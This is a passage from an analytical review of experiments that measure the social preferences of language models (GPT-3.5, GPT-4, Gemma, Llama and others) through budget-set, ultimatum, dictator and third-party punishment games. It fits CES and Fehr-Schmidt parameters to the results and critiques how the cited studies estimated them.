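A budget-set task varies the price of giving, so it can identify both parameters of CES utility, the weight on own payoff (a) and the curvature (r). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave such a task to GPT-3.5 and to 347 Americans. The estimated weight on own payoff was 0.512 for GPT-3.5 and 0.735 for the Americans. GPT-3.5's choices were also more consistent than the Americans', but only under one wording of the question.

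### Changing the price of giving

The design comes from Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002). Their 176 subjects, all economics students, divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow subject eight or eleven times. In one round, for example, a subject had 75 tokens, each worth 2 points to her if she kept it or 1 point to the other person if she gave it away. A point was worth ten cents. The price of giving is the number of points the subject gives up for each point the other person receives. It was 2 in this round and ranged from 1/4 to 4 over the experiment.

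Two of the rounds are enough to tell apart three simple types of chooser. Each cell shows the tokens passed, then the chooser's points and the other person's.

| Chooser | 75 tokens, price 2 (keep at 2 points, pass at 1) | 75 tokens, price 1/2 (keep at 1 point, pass at 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | passes 0: 150 and 0 | passes 0: 75 and 0 |
| Equality seeker | passes 50: 50 and 50 | passes 25: 50 and 50 |
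| Total maximizer | passes 0: 150 and 0 | passes 75: 0 and 150 |

At a price of 2, the selfish chooser and the total maximizer both keep everything. When the price falls below 1, the total maximizer gives everything away, while the selfish chooser still gives nothing. The equality seeker passes fewer tokens as the price falls, because each token does more to close the gap. In CES terms, the selfish chooser has a = 1, the total maximizer has a = 0.5 and r = 1, and the equality seeker has r approaching minus infinity.

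Andreoni and Miller's subjects passed an average of 15.5 tokens at the higher price and 22.7 at the lower one. The average response to price was mild, but individuals behaved very differently. About 23 percent were perfectly selfish, 14 percent always equalized the payoffs, and 6 percent always gave the tokens to whoever got more from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three types, which brought the shares to 47 percent selfish, 30 percent equality seekers and 22 percent total-payoff maximizers.

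They then fitted one CES function to each group of approximate types:

| Approximate type | Own weight a | Curvature r |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 |
| Nearly equality-seeking | 0.654 | −0.350 |
| Nearly total-maximizing | 0.576 | 0.669 |

The weight a can be misleading if read without r, because the implied gift depends on both. When the price is 1, a weight of 0.758 implies a gift of only about 5 tokens in 100 with r = 0.621, but would imply a gift of 24 with r near 0.

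With so few rounds per person, Andreoni and Miller had to pool subjects. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (a 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), instead had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices each by clicking on a graph. Twenty students were perfectly selfish. The researchers set aside the selfish and the very inconsistent students, then fitted a separate CES function to each of the remaining 45. Of these, 24 had an r clearly above 0, so they gave a larger share when giving was cheap. Five had an r near 0, and 16 had a negative r and leaned towards equality. Individual values ranged from r = 0.99 with a = 0.50, almost a pure total maximizer, to r = −5.37 with a = 0.66 and beyond, so no single pair of values describes even these 45 students.

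### Testing for consistency before fitting

Fitted values of a and r mean little if a subject's choices contradict one another. Suppose that at a price of 2 she keeps 10 of her 75 tokens, so she receives 20 and the other person receives 65. At a price of 1/2 she keeps 65 tokens, so she receives 65 and the other person receives 20. In each round she could have had the other round's outcome for 52.5 tokens (32.5 for the payoff of 65 and 20 for the payoff of 20) and used the remaining 22.5 to make someone better off. Her choices therefore rank each outcome above the other, which is inconsistent with any utility function that rises with both payoffs.

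The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A chosen outcome is revealed preferred to every other outcome the chooser could have afforded at the time. If a chain of these preferences leads from A to B, GARP forbids choosing B in a round where A would have cost less than the whole budget. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced them.

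The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how bad the violations are. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink every budget and remove the contradictions. In the example, each outcome costs 52.5 of the 75 tokens available in the other round, so the CCEI is 52.5/75 = 0.70. A score of 1 means the choices contain no violations, apart from any that a tiny change would remove. Researchers often treat 0.95 as good enough, and only 3 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects scored lower.

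The index depends on the number of rounds, because more rounds create more chances for a contradiction. Fisman and colleagues calculate that random choices would score 0.91 on average over 8 rounds and 0.60 over 50. This partly explains why only 41 of their 76 students reached 0.95. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 with the average of 0.918 in earlier human studies, which used various designs. Chen and colleagues' own human sample is a better benchmark because it faced the same task.

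The CCEI also doesn't measure generosity. Someone who keeps every token in every round and someone who gives every token away both score a perfect 1.

### The task for GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, with the sampling temperature set to 0. They prompted it to act as "a human decision maker" and choose the solutions it liked most. In the social task, it divided 100 points between itself and a new anonymous partner. In each round, they gave it two exchange rates, such as 0.8 dollars for every point it kept and 0.2 dollars for every point it gave. They drew the rates at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one rate 0.5 or higher.

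Each run had 25 rounds, sent one after another, and the researchers repeated the run 100 times with new exchange rates. They also ran three parallel tasks, in which the model divided the 100 points between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, or between meat and tomatoes. The model's payoffs were hypothetical.

Chen and colleagues recruited 347 Americans, representative of the US population, online in July 2023. Participants answered the same questions as GPT-3.5 for a $6 fee, and one in 30 received a bonus that could depend on a randomly chosen decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to a baseline condition or one of two variations in wording. Judging by the sample sizes in the paper's regressions, 115 people were in the baseline, so the main comparison is between 100 runs of one model and 115 people.

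In the social task, GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI of 0.997, compared with 0.967 for the people. Eighty-one of its 100 runs and about 52 percent of the people had no violations. Random choices on the same budgets would score about 0.72. GPT-3.5 also responded more reliably to prices. The rank correlation between the relative price of the two payoffs and their relative size was −0.951 for the model and −0.681 for the people. A correlation of −1 means that a payoff always shrinks relative to the other when it becomes relatively more expensive.

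### The fitted weight and curvature

Chen and colleagues then fitted CES utility to every run and every person with a CCEI of at least 0.95. They modeled choice noise as a random error in the share of points kept, rather than with a softmax rule. They made one estimate from all the choices pooled and a separate one for each run or person.

| Social task | Own weight a | Curvature r |
|---|---|---|
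| People, pooled (standard error) | 0.735 (0.012) | 0.330 (0.028) |
| GPT-3.5, pooled (standard error) | 0.512 (0.004) | 0.520 (0.004) |
| People, mean of individual fits (standard deviation) | 0.751 (0.203) | −0.557 (3.439) |
| GPT-3.5, mean of individual fits (standard deviation) | 0.513 (0.019) | 0.525 (0.047) |

On the common scale, the weight on the other player's payoff when the two payoffs are equal is 0.488 for GPT-3.5 and 0.265 for the Americans. The two methods give similar estimates of a. Their human estimates of r differ because r cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few people who strongly favour equality can pull the mean far below zero. The pooled r of 0.330 is a better guide to average behaviour.

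In the social task, the model's parameters differ greatly from the human ones, though the paper's abstract describes them as slightly different. The table shows this by giving the number of points or tokens, out of 100, that a chooser with each set of parameters would give away, ignoring choice noise.

| Chooser | Price 2 | Price 1 | Price 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, pooled fit | 30 | 48 | 66 |
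| People in Chen and colleagues, pooled fit | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| Andreoni and Miller, nearly selfish | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Andreoni and Miller, nearly equality-seeking | 43 | 38 | 34 |
| Andreoni and Miller, nearly total-maximizing | 9 | 28 | 62 |

GPT-3.5 most resembles the students who come close to maximizing the total payoff. Like them, it gives much more when giving is cheap. But at a price of 1 it gives almost half, while they give little more than a quarter, and at a price of 2 it gives over three times as much as they do. None of the three approximate types weights self and other so evenly while responding so strongly to price. Some individual students may well do so, since Fisman and colleagues found students almost everywhere between the pure types.

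The estimate of 0.520 happens to support the r = 1/2 that Mei and colleagues assumed for ChatGPT's dictator gifts. The weights on GPT-3.5's own payoff differ more. Mei and colleagues estimated 0.582 with a logit model, under a different prompt.

### Splitting the points in proportion to the rates

Values near 0.5 for both parameters can be read more simply as a rule of dividing the points in the same proportion as the two exchange rates, which is the best choice when a = 0.5 and r = 0.5. If a point is worth 0.8 dollars to the chooser and 0.2 dollars to the partner, the chooser keeps 80 points and gives 20. At prices of 2, 1 and 1/2, this rule produces gifts of 33, 50 and 67 points, close to the 30, 48 and 66 that the fit implies for GPT-3.5. In a comprehension check with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the model's answer was to keep 80 points and give 20.

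The parallel tasks make this interpretation more plausible. All four utility functions lead to the same equation for the best choice, so their parameters are directly comparable:

| Task | GPT-3.5, a and r | People, a and r |
|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.508 and 0.488 | 0.618 and 0.335 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.504 and 0.466 | 0.513 and 0.981 |
| Self and partner | 0.512 and 0.520 | 0.735 and 0.330 |
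| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 and 0.491 | 0.583 and 0.386 |

GPT-3.5's parameters barely change with what it is dividing, while the people's change a good deal. The model weighs a stranger's money against its own much as it weighs tomatoes against meat. Equal concern for the other player could produce the social estimates, but it would then be a coincidence that the model's preferences over food, risk and delay gave nearly the same numbers. A habit of matching points to the stated rates explains all four rows. Chen and colleagues do not test this rule, and it does not fit exactly, since r in the social task is slightly but clearly above 0.5.

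The rule would also explain the high consistency. Anyone who follows it exactly maximizes a CES function and so cannot violate GARP. A CCEI near 1 therefore shows that the model's answers follow a stable pattern, but the choices alone are not enough to tell whether that pattern comes from caring about the partner or from the layout of the numbers.

### How much less varied is the model?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's preferences are much more homogeneous than people's. The standard deviation of a is 0.019 across runs and 0.203 across people, a ratio of more than ten. The ratio for r is over 70, but this exaggerates the difference. Someone who keeps everything provides no information about r, and the researchers excluded only people with a CCEI below 0.95, so the fits can include selfish subjects whose r is close to arbitrary.

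The comparison of a has a different problem, because 100 runs of one model are more like one person repeating the task than like 100 people. At temperature 0, the exchange rates are the main thing that changes between runs. If the model followed a CES function exactly, every run would yield the same a and r whatever the rates were. The spread of 0.019 therefore reflects how far the answers depart from that function and how precisely 25 rounds can estimate its parameters. The human spread includes this kind of error too, but most of it presumably comes from differences between people.

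Another calculation in the appendix supports the same point without using a utility function. Chen and colleagues built artificial choosers by mixing choices from different GPT-3.5 runs or from different people. In the social task, 99.8 percent of the human mixtures violated GARP, against 26 percent of the GPT-3.5 mixtures. Among individual GPT-3.5 runs, 19 percent violated it. A mixture of runs is therefore almost as consistent as a single run, and the runs are nearly interchangeable, as one would expect from repeated use of one model.

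The low temperature is not the main reason for the small spread. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the standard deviation of a only to 0.025, and made nearly 10 percent of responses unusable. Changing the persona had even less effect. The average a stayed between 0.511 and 0.513 whether the researchers told the model to act as a female or male decision maker, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker.

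This is better evidence of homogeneity than the repeated runs, because GPT-3.5's choices stayed the same even when the prompt described different people. Chen and colleagues contrast this with human behaviour, which often varies with demographic characteristics. In their human sample, however, the weight on own payoff in the social task has no clear relation to gender, age, race or education. Changing a one-word demographic label is therefore a weak test, since the label would not predict much about a person's generosity either. The large human differences lie within these groups, and the study did not try prompts that described different tastes for giving.

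### Price wording and listed options

The baseline prompt gave each rate as dollars per point. In the price-framing condition, the same rate appeared as points per dollar, so "0.8 dollars for every point" became "1 dollar for every 1.25 points". The available payoffs were the same, apart from rounding. In the discrete-choice condition, the model picked one of 11 pairs of payoffs instead of dividing points.

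| GPT-3.5, social task | Average CCEI | Runs with CCEI below 0.9 | Rank correlation of relative price and relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.997 | none or very few | −0.951 |
| Price framing | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 |
| Discrete choice | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |

Under the price framing, GPT-3.5 was about as consistent as a random chooser in the social task, and its average CCEI was as low as that of the earlier example of two contradictory choices. The positive correlation means that its own payoff tended to rise relative to its partner's when its own money became relatively more expensive. Consistency fell less in the other three tasks, where the average CCEI dropped only to between 0.88 and 0.90.

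Both changes affected people much less than GPT-3.5. Across all four tasks, the price framing lowered the average CCEI by 0.154 for GPT-3.5 and by 0.027 for people. Listing the options lowered it by 0.147 for GPT-3.5 and by 0.009 for people, too little to distinguish from no change.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar price wording pushed the model towards even splits, which are common in texts about dividing things. That cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who always divided the points 50/50 would be maximizing a CES function with r near 0, and would have a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1. The model also did not simply divide its points in proportion to the listed rates. At 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, that rule would put 20 points on itself and 80 on the partner, for $16 each, and it would equalize the payoffs in every round without a contradiction. A mixture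 of several rules, or errors in converting the rates, fits the low score better.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that when the options are listed, the model tends to pick the first or last, where one player gets everything. They report many more of these extreme choices than in the baseline. In a comprehension question, however, the model was offered $40 for itself and $10 for the other person, or $72 and $2, and it chose the more equal pair, citing fairness. The a and r fitted to its baseline choices predict that it would prefer $72 and $2. This is only one answer, but it shows that the fitted parameters may carry over poorly to another format.

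Chen and colleagues did not estimate a and r in either variation because consistency was so low. The value of 0.512 therefore applies only to GPT-3.5-Turbo under the dollars-per-point wording, and estimating a value for another wording or a later model would require a new experiment.

### Consistency in later models

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) extends the consistency test to 39 models from several developers, using moral questions instead of money. Each model answered, on a scale from 0 to 5, five questions such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, it chose from 100 sets of answers limited by a budget-like constraint that changed every round. Seror listed the options because models often made arithmetic errors when they had to satisfy the constraint themselves.

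The limited lists can force even a consistent chooser into violations, so Seror compared each model's score with the scores of random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 percent of the random choosers, and two more beat 90 percent. The other 30 did not pass at any level he used. These results are much weaker than GPT-3.5's 0.997, but the two tests differ in most respects, including the number of rounds, the subject and the use of listed options, which had also lowered GPT-3.5's score.

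The seven models that passed at the 95 percent level have fitted ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. Either a balanced moral view or a habit of choosing the middle would produce such estimates, and the same is true of GPT-3.5's even division of points.

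## Envy and guilt fitted from ultimatum games

Dictator gifts and budget-set choices reveal little about envy, because a chooser who dislikes having less than the other player can usually avoid it. A responder in the ultimatum game can avoid this only by giving up money, so the lowest offer she accepts determines her envy parameter α. Researchers have estimated α for chat models this way since 2024. They have also tried to estimate the guilt parameter β from the same models' offers, but that works much less well.

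### From the lowest acceptable offer to α

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the lowest share of the money that a responder accepts is s = α/(1 + 2α). Solving for α gives

α = s/(1 − 2s)

A responder who accepts $1 of $100 but nothing less has an α of 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01. If her minimum is $30, α is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and if it is $40, α is 2. If her minimum is $50, the denominator is zero and α has no finite value.

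α rises very steeply as the threshold approaches half the stake. Raising the threshold from $10 to $11 increases α only from 0.125 to 0.141, while raising it from $45 to $46 increases α from 4.5 to 5.75. Averaging thresholds before converting them can therefore give a misleading α. For example, GPT-4's answers in the classroom comparison clustered at $1 and $50. The midpoint of $25.50 gives an α of 0.52, which describes neither cluster.

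Whole-dollar offers make the estimate of α somewhat imprecise. If a responder accepts $3 of $10 but rejects $2, her α lies between 0.33 and 0.75, and the formula returns the upper end. Choice noise causes less trouble here than in other tasks because, under the softmax rule, a responder accepts half the time exactly where accepting and rejecting have equal utility, whatever the temperature τ. A researcher can therefore estimate α without estimating τ by repeating each offer many times and finding where acceptance passes 50 percent.

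### Why an offer does not reveal guilt

A proposer who offers a share x, up to one half, has to consider how likely the responder is to accept. If she puts that probability at p(x), her expected utility is

p(x)·[(1 − x) − β(1 − 2x)]

Her offer depends on both β and her beliefs, and the researcher observes only the offer. Suppose she is dividing $100 and is certain of the smallest amount the responder will accept:

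| Smallest offer she expects the responder to accept | Values of β for which $40 is her best offer | Values of β for which $50 is her best offer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | above 0.5 |
| $40 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| $50 | none | any |

An equal offer is consistent with both a β of 0.9 and a β of 0. Fehr and Schmidt got their values of β from human offers by assuming that proposers know how responders in general behave. A researcher fitting β to a chat model has to make a similar assumption or separately measure how the model predicts responders will behave.

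Having the same chooser also play a dictator game helps, because the recipient in that game cannot reject the split. If raising an offer never makes it less likely to be accepted, a proposer should offer at least as much as she would give as dictator. A lower offer would give her a split she likes less and would be no more likely to be accepted.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared how much ten models offered in the two games. They adapted the instructions of an experiment in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and asked each model 150 times per condition. Five models offered more as ultimatum proposers than as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave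 more as dictators.

Offers in the ultimatum game can be a misleading measure of guilt. As dictator, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing, which puts its β below 0.5. As proposer, it most often offered one rupee but also made many larger offers, and in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it considered how little it could offer without being refused. The larger offers are therefore evidence of fear of rejection, not guilt. Neither motive explains why the five models that gave less as proposers than as dictators did so. Wording may contribute, since the instructions in the Indian experiment were written to draw low offers.

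### Six models from 2023 and early 2024

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) was probably the first study to fit both Fehr-Schmidt parameters to several chat models. It tested nine models and kept the six that correctly worked out what each player would receive from an offer in more than 80 percent of answers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. The three GPT versions date from June 2023 to January 2024.

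The prompt explained the rules, asked for either a whole-dollar offer or a decision to accept or reject, and required a calculation and a reason. Ross and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a sampling temperature of 1. Their chart of the fitted parameters lists 56 game settings, but the appendix describes only 10 for the ultimatum game, with pools of $2 to $10. The number 56 also appears with their gambling game, so it may be a mistake here. To show the uncertainty, they drew 10 answers per setting and recalculated the parameters, repeating this 50 times.

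For α they used the threshold formula, taking the lowest offer that a model accepted more than half the time. For β they used

β = 1 − average share offered

In this formula, a more generous proposer has a lower guilt parameter (β), and a model that offered nothing would have a β of 1. The table applies the formula to the average offers that Ross and colleagues report and to the human average of around 40 percent that Polachek and colleagues cite.

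| Proposer | Average offer | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| People | about 40% | about 0.60 |

Ross and colleagues concluded that the models have more guilt than people, though elsewhere in the paper they describe the models' guilt as generally following human behaviour. They took their human benchmark from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, in which the guilt parameter β averages 0.315. But Fehr and Schmidt calculated β differently, so the finding of extra guilt depends on comparing numbers from two incompatible methods. Under the formula that Ross and colleagues applied to the models, people would have more guilt than any of the six models.

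The formula is correct for a different task, in which a player chooses between keeping the whole pool P, which leaves the other player nothing, and taking an equal payoff of x each. The first option has a utility of P − βP and the second a utility of x, so β = 1 − x/P if she is indifferent. A lower x means more guilt because she gives up the pool for less. Mariana Blanco and two colleagues, whose 2011 method Ross and colleagues cite, estimated β from choices of this kind, but an ultimatum offer is not an equal payoff that makes a player indifferent to keeping the whole pool.

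Four of the six models offered between 46 and 51 percent on average, which is consistent with a β above 0.5, or with a tendency to avoid rejection or to split evenly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62 percent is harder to explain, and its offers also shifted significantly when the answer format changed.

The finding on envy is more reliable. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people typically do, and so had a lower α. The human benchmark averages 0.85, close to the 0.83 that the later meta-analysis implies for strategic games, so the comparison doesn't depend on the 1999 assumptions. The exception was Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. No value of α produces this behavior, since even the most envious Fehr-Schmidt responder accepts an equal split, but Ross and colleagues treat it as an extremely large α and leave it off the chart.

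Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorized answers from published experiments. They used small pools and reworded prompts, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The Gemma estimate

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, repeated the ultimatum experiment with Google's Gemma-7B. They again used pools of $2 to $10, whole-dollar offers and 100 repetitions at temperature 1, and estimated envy (α) at about 0.454 and guilt (β) at about 0.542. They say this reverses the usual human pattern of envy exceeding guilt, and compare it with the results in Jillian Ross's MIT thesis, *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*.

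Gemma's α of 0.454 is inconsistent with the choices Corazzini and colleagues describe. It implies a lowest acceptable share of 0.454/(1 + 2 × 0.454), or about 24 percent, so Gemma should reject offers of $1 and $2 out of $10. But they put its acceptance threshold close to 1 and conclude that it accepts any positive offer. If Gemma accepts $1 out of $10 more than half the time, its α is at most 0.125.

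Corazzini and colleagues give the utility function but no formula for turning choices into parameters. They say only that they estimate α from the lowest offer Gemma accepts more than half the time and β from the average offer. They probably used the same two formulas as Ross and colleagues, whose formula for β gives exactly the reported 0.542 if the average offer is 45.8 percent. Gemma's offers in a second part of the study averaged close to that, at 46 to 48 percent.

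In that case the small pools probably inflated α. A responder who accepts every positive whole-dollar offer has a threshold of $1 in every pool, but $1 is a large share of a small pool:

| Pool | $1 as a share of the pool | α from the threshold formula |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | no finite value |
| $3 | 33% | 1.00 |
| $4 | 25% | 0.50 |
| $6 | 17% | 0.25 |
| $10 | 10% | 0.125 |

The same behaviour gives an α anywhere from 0.125 upwards, with an average of 0.34 over pools of $3 to $10. The higher values in the table are upper limits because there were no smaller offers, and only the $10 pool gives a tight limit. An α of 0.454 requires a threshold somewhat above $1, such as an average of $1.43 in an average pool of $6. This is plausible, because when Corazzini and colleagues told Gemma that the players were a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, the average thresholds were $1.46 to $1.52.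 But averages that high suggest that Gemma rejected $1 in some pools, which contradicts the statement that it accepts any positive offer.

The α estimate of 0.454 is therefore not a valid measure of envy. If the description of Gemma's choices is right, α is between 0 and 0.125. If Gemma did refuse some low offers, estimating α would require its acceptance rate for each offer in each pool. The β estimate of 0.542 isn't valid either. Corazzini and colleagues interpret it as a sign of generosity, but the formula they appear to have used would have given Gemma a lower β if it had offered more.

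Even at face value, an envy estimate of 0.454 would not show that Gemma is much less envious than people in general. Corazzini and colleagues compare the estimate with a typical human range of 0.6 to 1.0, which they attribute to Fehr and Schmidt. But it is almost identical to the meta-analysis average of 0.469 over all tasks, though well below the average for strategic games. The differences between the Joseph and Kelly prompts are too small to matter much, with offers differing by at most two percentage points and thresholds by six cents. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

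### Selfish, human-like and "altruistic" offers

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to play both roles in ultimatum games, splitting $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether its opponent was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, with prompts that didn't mention fairness or assign a persona. As responder, the model stated the lowest share it would accept.

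Araujo and Uhlig don't fit a utility function, but the threshold formula makes it possible to add an approximate α to their averages:

| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | α at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
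| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Four of the six models would be less envious than the average person in strategic games. Mistral's value is unreliable because its threshold is close to one half and its answers varied a lot. The small Llama's average combines two patterns, since it demanded at least half in most situations but accepted very little when it played for itself against another AI.

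Araujo and Uhlig sort the behaviour into three modes. In the selfish mode, which they name after Star Trek's Spock, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts nearly anything. GPT-5 mini comes closest to this mode. In the human mode, a proposer offers roughly 40 to 50 percent and a responder rejects low offers. In the altruistic mode, a proposer gives away more than half. The same model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI and about 20 percent when it advised a human.

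The share DeepSeek offered another AI also fell as the stakes rose, from about 54 percent of $10 to about 6 percent of $10,000, according to a regression that fits its offers closely. The Fehr-Schmidt formula alone can't explain this drop, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies every utility by 1,000 and leaves the best share unchanged. But the drop could be explained if larger stakes made the proposer expect fewer rejections. DeepSeek's own lowest acceptable share did fall by about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in the stakes.

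The altruistic offers are the hardest to fit. Beyond an equal split, each dollar the proposer gives away also puts her two dollars further behind the other player. She would do this for the other player's benefit only if α were below −0.5, that is, if she put more weight on the richer player's money than on her own. The small Llama's offers would need such an α, but its demands as a responder imply a strongly positive one. No single α fits both roles unless the proposer expects responders to reject equal splits.

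Araujo and Uhlig therefore read the reasons that the models gave. In many answers, the models treat rejection as the main danger and recommend a large offer as the safest way to get something. Mistral, advising a human who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 for this reason. Other answers misuse game theory, for example by calling the game zero-sum or claiming that a generous split is an equilibrium. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

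Mistral's advice is a poor way to maximize earnings. Keeping $1 instead of $5 earns more only if the responder would reject an equal split more than 80 percent of the time, and students in the classroom data accepted one 92 percent of the time. The models' stated reasons may also be justifications for offers they would have made anyway. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale doesn't show that the offer came from coherent optimization. One could test whether the reasons affect the offer by telling the model that the responder accepts everything and seeing whether the offer falls.

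They also suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful, has made some models too polite to bargain. This is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't compare models before and after that training. Assuming that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25 percent, they estimate that all six models give up a large part of the money they could have earned. This estimate reflects more than generosity, because it counts any offer below 25 percent as a total loss. A selfish proposer who offers 5 percent therefore scores as badly as one who gives everything away.

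### Five consumer chatbots

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. It used the same four stakes and the same pairings of people and AIs, and collected 6,832 answers as proposer and 8,532 as responder. All five models offered between 30 and 47 percent of the stake on average, compared with 7.5 to 67.9 percent for the six earlier models.

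Gu suggests that alignment training has narrowed the models' behaviour towards human norms. This is possible, but the two sets of models also differ in size. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models on a notebook computer, and the two with the most generous average offers were also the two smallest, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A set of large commercial chatbots could look more human only because it contains no models that small. A range of averages can also hide extreme offers in particular situations, as Llama 3.3 70B's average of 44 percent did.

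The chatbots still responded to who was playing. Their offers rose by 4 to 25 percentage points when the responder was human, and their lowest acceptable shares rose by 11 to 26 points when they acted for a human. For a chatbot that would otherwise accept 10 percent, a rise of 20 points would take α from 0.125, which is very little envy, to 0.75, which is nearly the human average for strategic games. Researchers estimating α for one of these chatbots therefore have to specify whose money is at stake. For all five chatbots, the lowest acceptable share also fell as the stakes rose.

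Gu interprets the sensitivity to people as "identity internalization", in which repeated training on human feedback leads the models to behave as if they were human. A more modest explanation is that most descriptions of ultimatum games in the training data are about people, so a prompt that mentions a person leads the models to reproduce the results in those descriptions. Offers and thresholds alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Although their offers were human-like, the chatbots bargained ineffectively, giving up 25 to 63 percent of the feasible payoff.

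### Punishing unfairness between strangers

A model with a low α may still object to unfair splits. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that models reacted strongly to unfair treatment of others in a third-party punishment game, where an observer can pay to punish one player for treating another unfairly.

Two players earn 30 points together, and the first decides whether to divide them 15:15 or in one of five unequal splits from 16:14 to 20:10. A third person, the observer, has 10 points of her own and can pay to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The price is set at between 0 and 9 points each round, and the second player gains nothing from the reduction. Each combination of split and price appears once, for a total of 60 rounds.

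Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model once per participant, giving it a persona based on that person's age, gender and personality scores. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment cost more. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, so they responded to a 16:14 split almost as they did to a 20:10 split.

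The models were also less sensitive than people to the cost of punishment. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the other two, but still less sensitive. People received real money, though only 0.01 yuan per point, while the models' points were hypothetical.

The design may have encouraged punishment. The personas included a score for sensitivity to injustice, and the main experiment required a rating of how pleasant and how intense the observer's feelings were before each decision. In a second experiment without the rating, both people and models punished less, and the rating made a larger difference for every model except o3-mini than it did for people. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models use emotion to guide decisions. The request for a rating does change the choices,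 but it could do so simply by drawing attention to the unfairness. People also solved an arithmetic problem on the same rating grid and punished less than after the emotion rating, which rules out the grid itself as the cause for people.

These are not the same models, versions or prompts as in the ultimatum studies, so the contrast with low envy is between experiments and not within one model. There is also a difference in principle. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can be applied to the observer by averaging the envy and guilt penalties over the two other players. If the first player keeps 15 + d points, the second gets 15 − d, and punishment costs c, then punishing changes the observer's utility by

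−c + (α/2)(5 + d − c) − (β/2)(10 − c)

At a 16:14 split, d is 1. Even with no guilt, the observer needs an α above 2 to pay 3 points and an α above 10 to pay 5. At a cost of 6 or more, the middle term is zero or negative, so no amount of envy makes punishment worthwhile. An extremely envious observer would therefore punish a 16:14 split at six of the ten cost levels. She would also punish an equal split at five levels, because the first player would still have more than she does.

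The formula thus treats the two splits almost alike, while the models treated them very differently. It compares the observer with each player but never compares the players with each other, so it can't represent an objection to unfairness between two strangers. That would require a separate term for the gap between the other two players, or for the first player's departure from an equal split. An α fitted to ultimatum responses gives no information about that term's size. A responder's refusal of a low offer combines envy, retaliation and any general rule against unequal splits, and a model can accept almost any offer made to it while punishing a one-point inequality between others.

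## Inequity aversion fitted from dictator games in open-weight models

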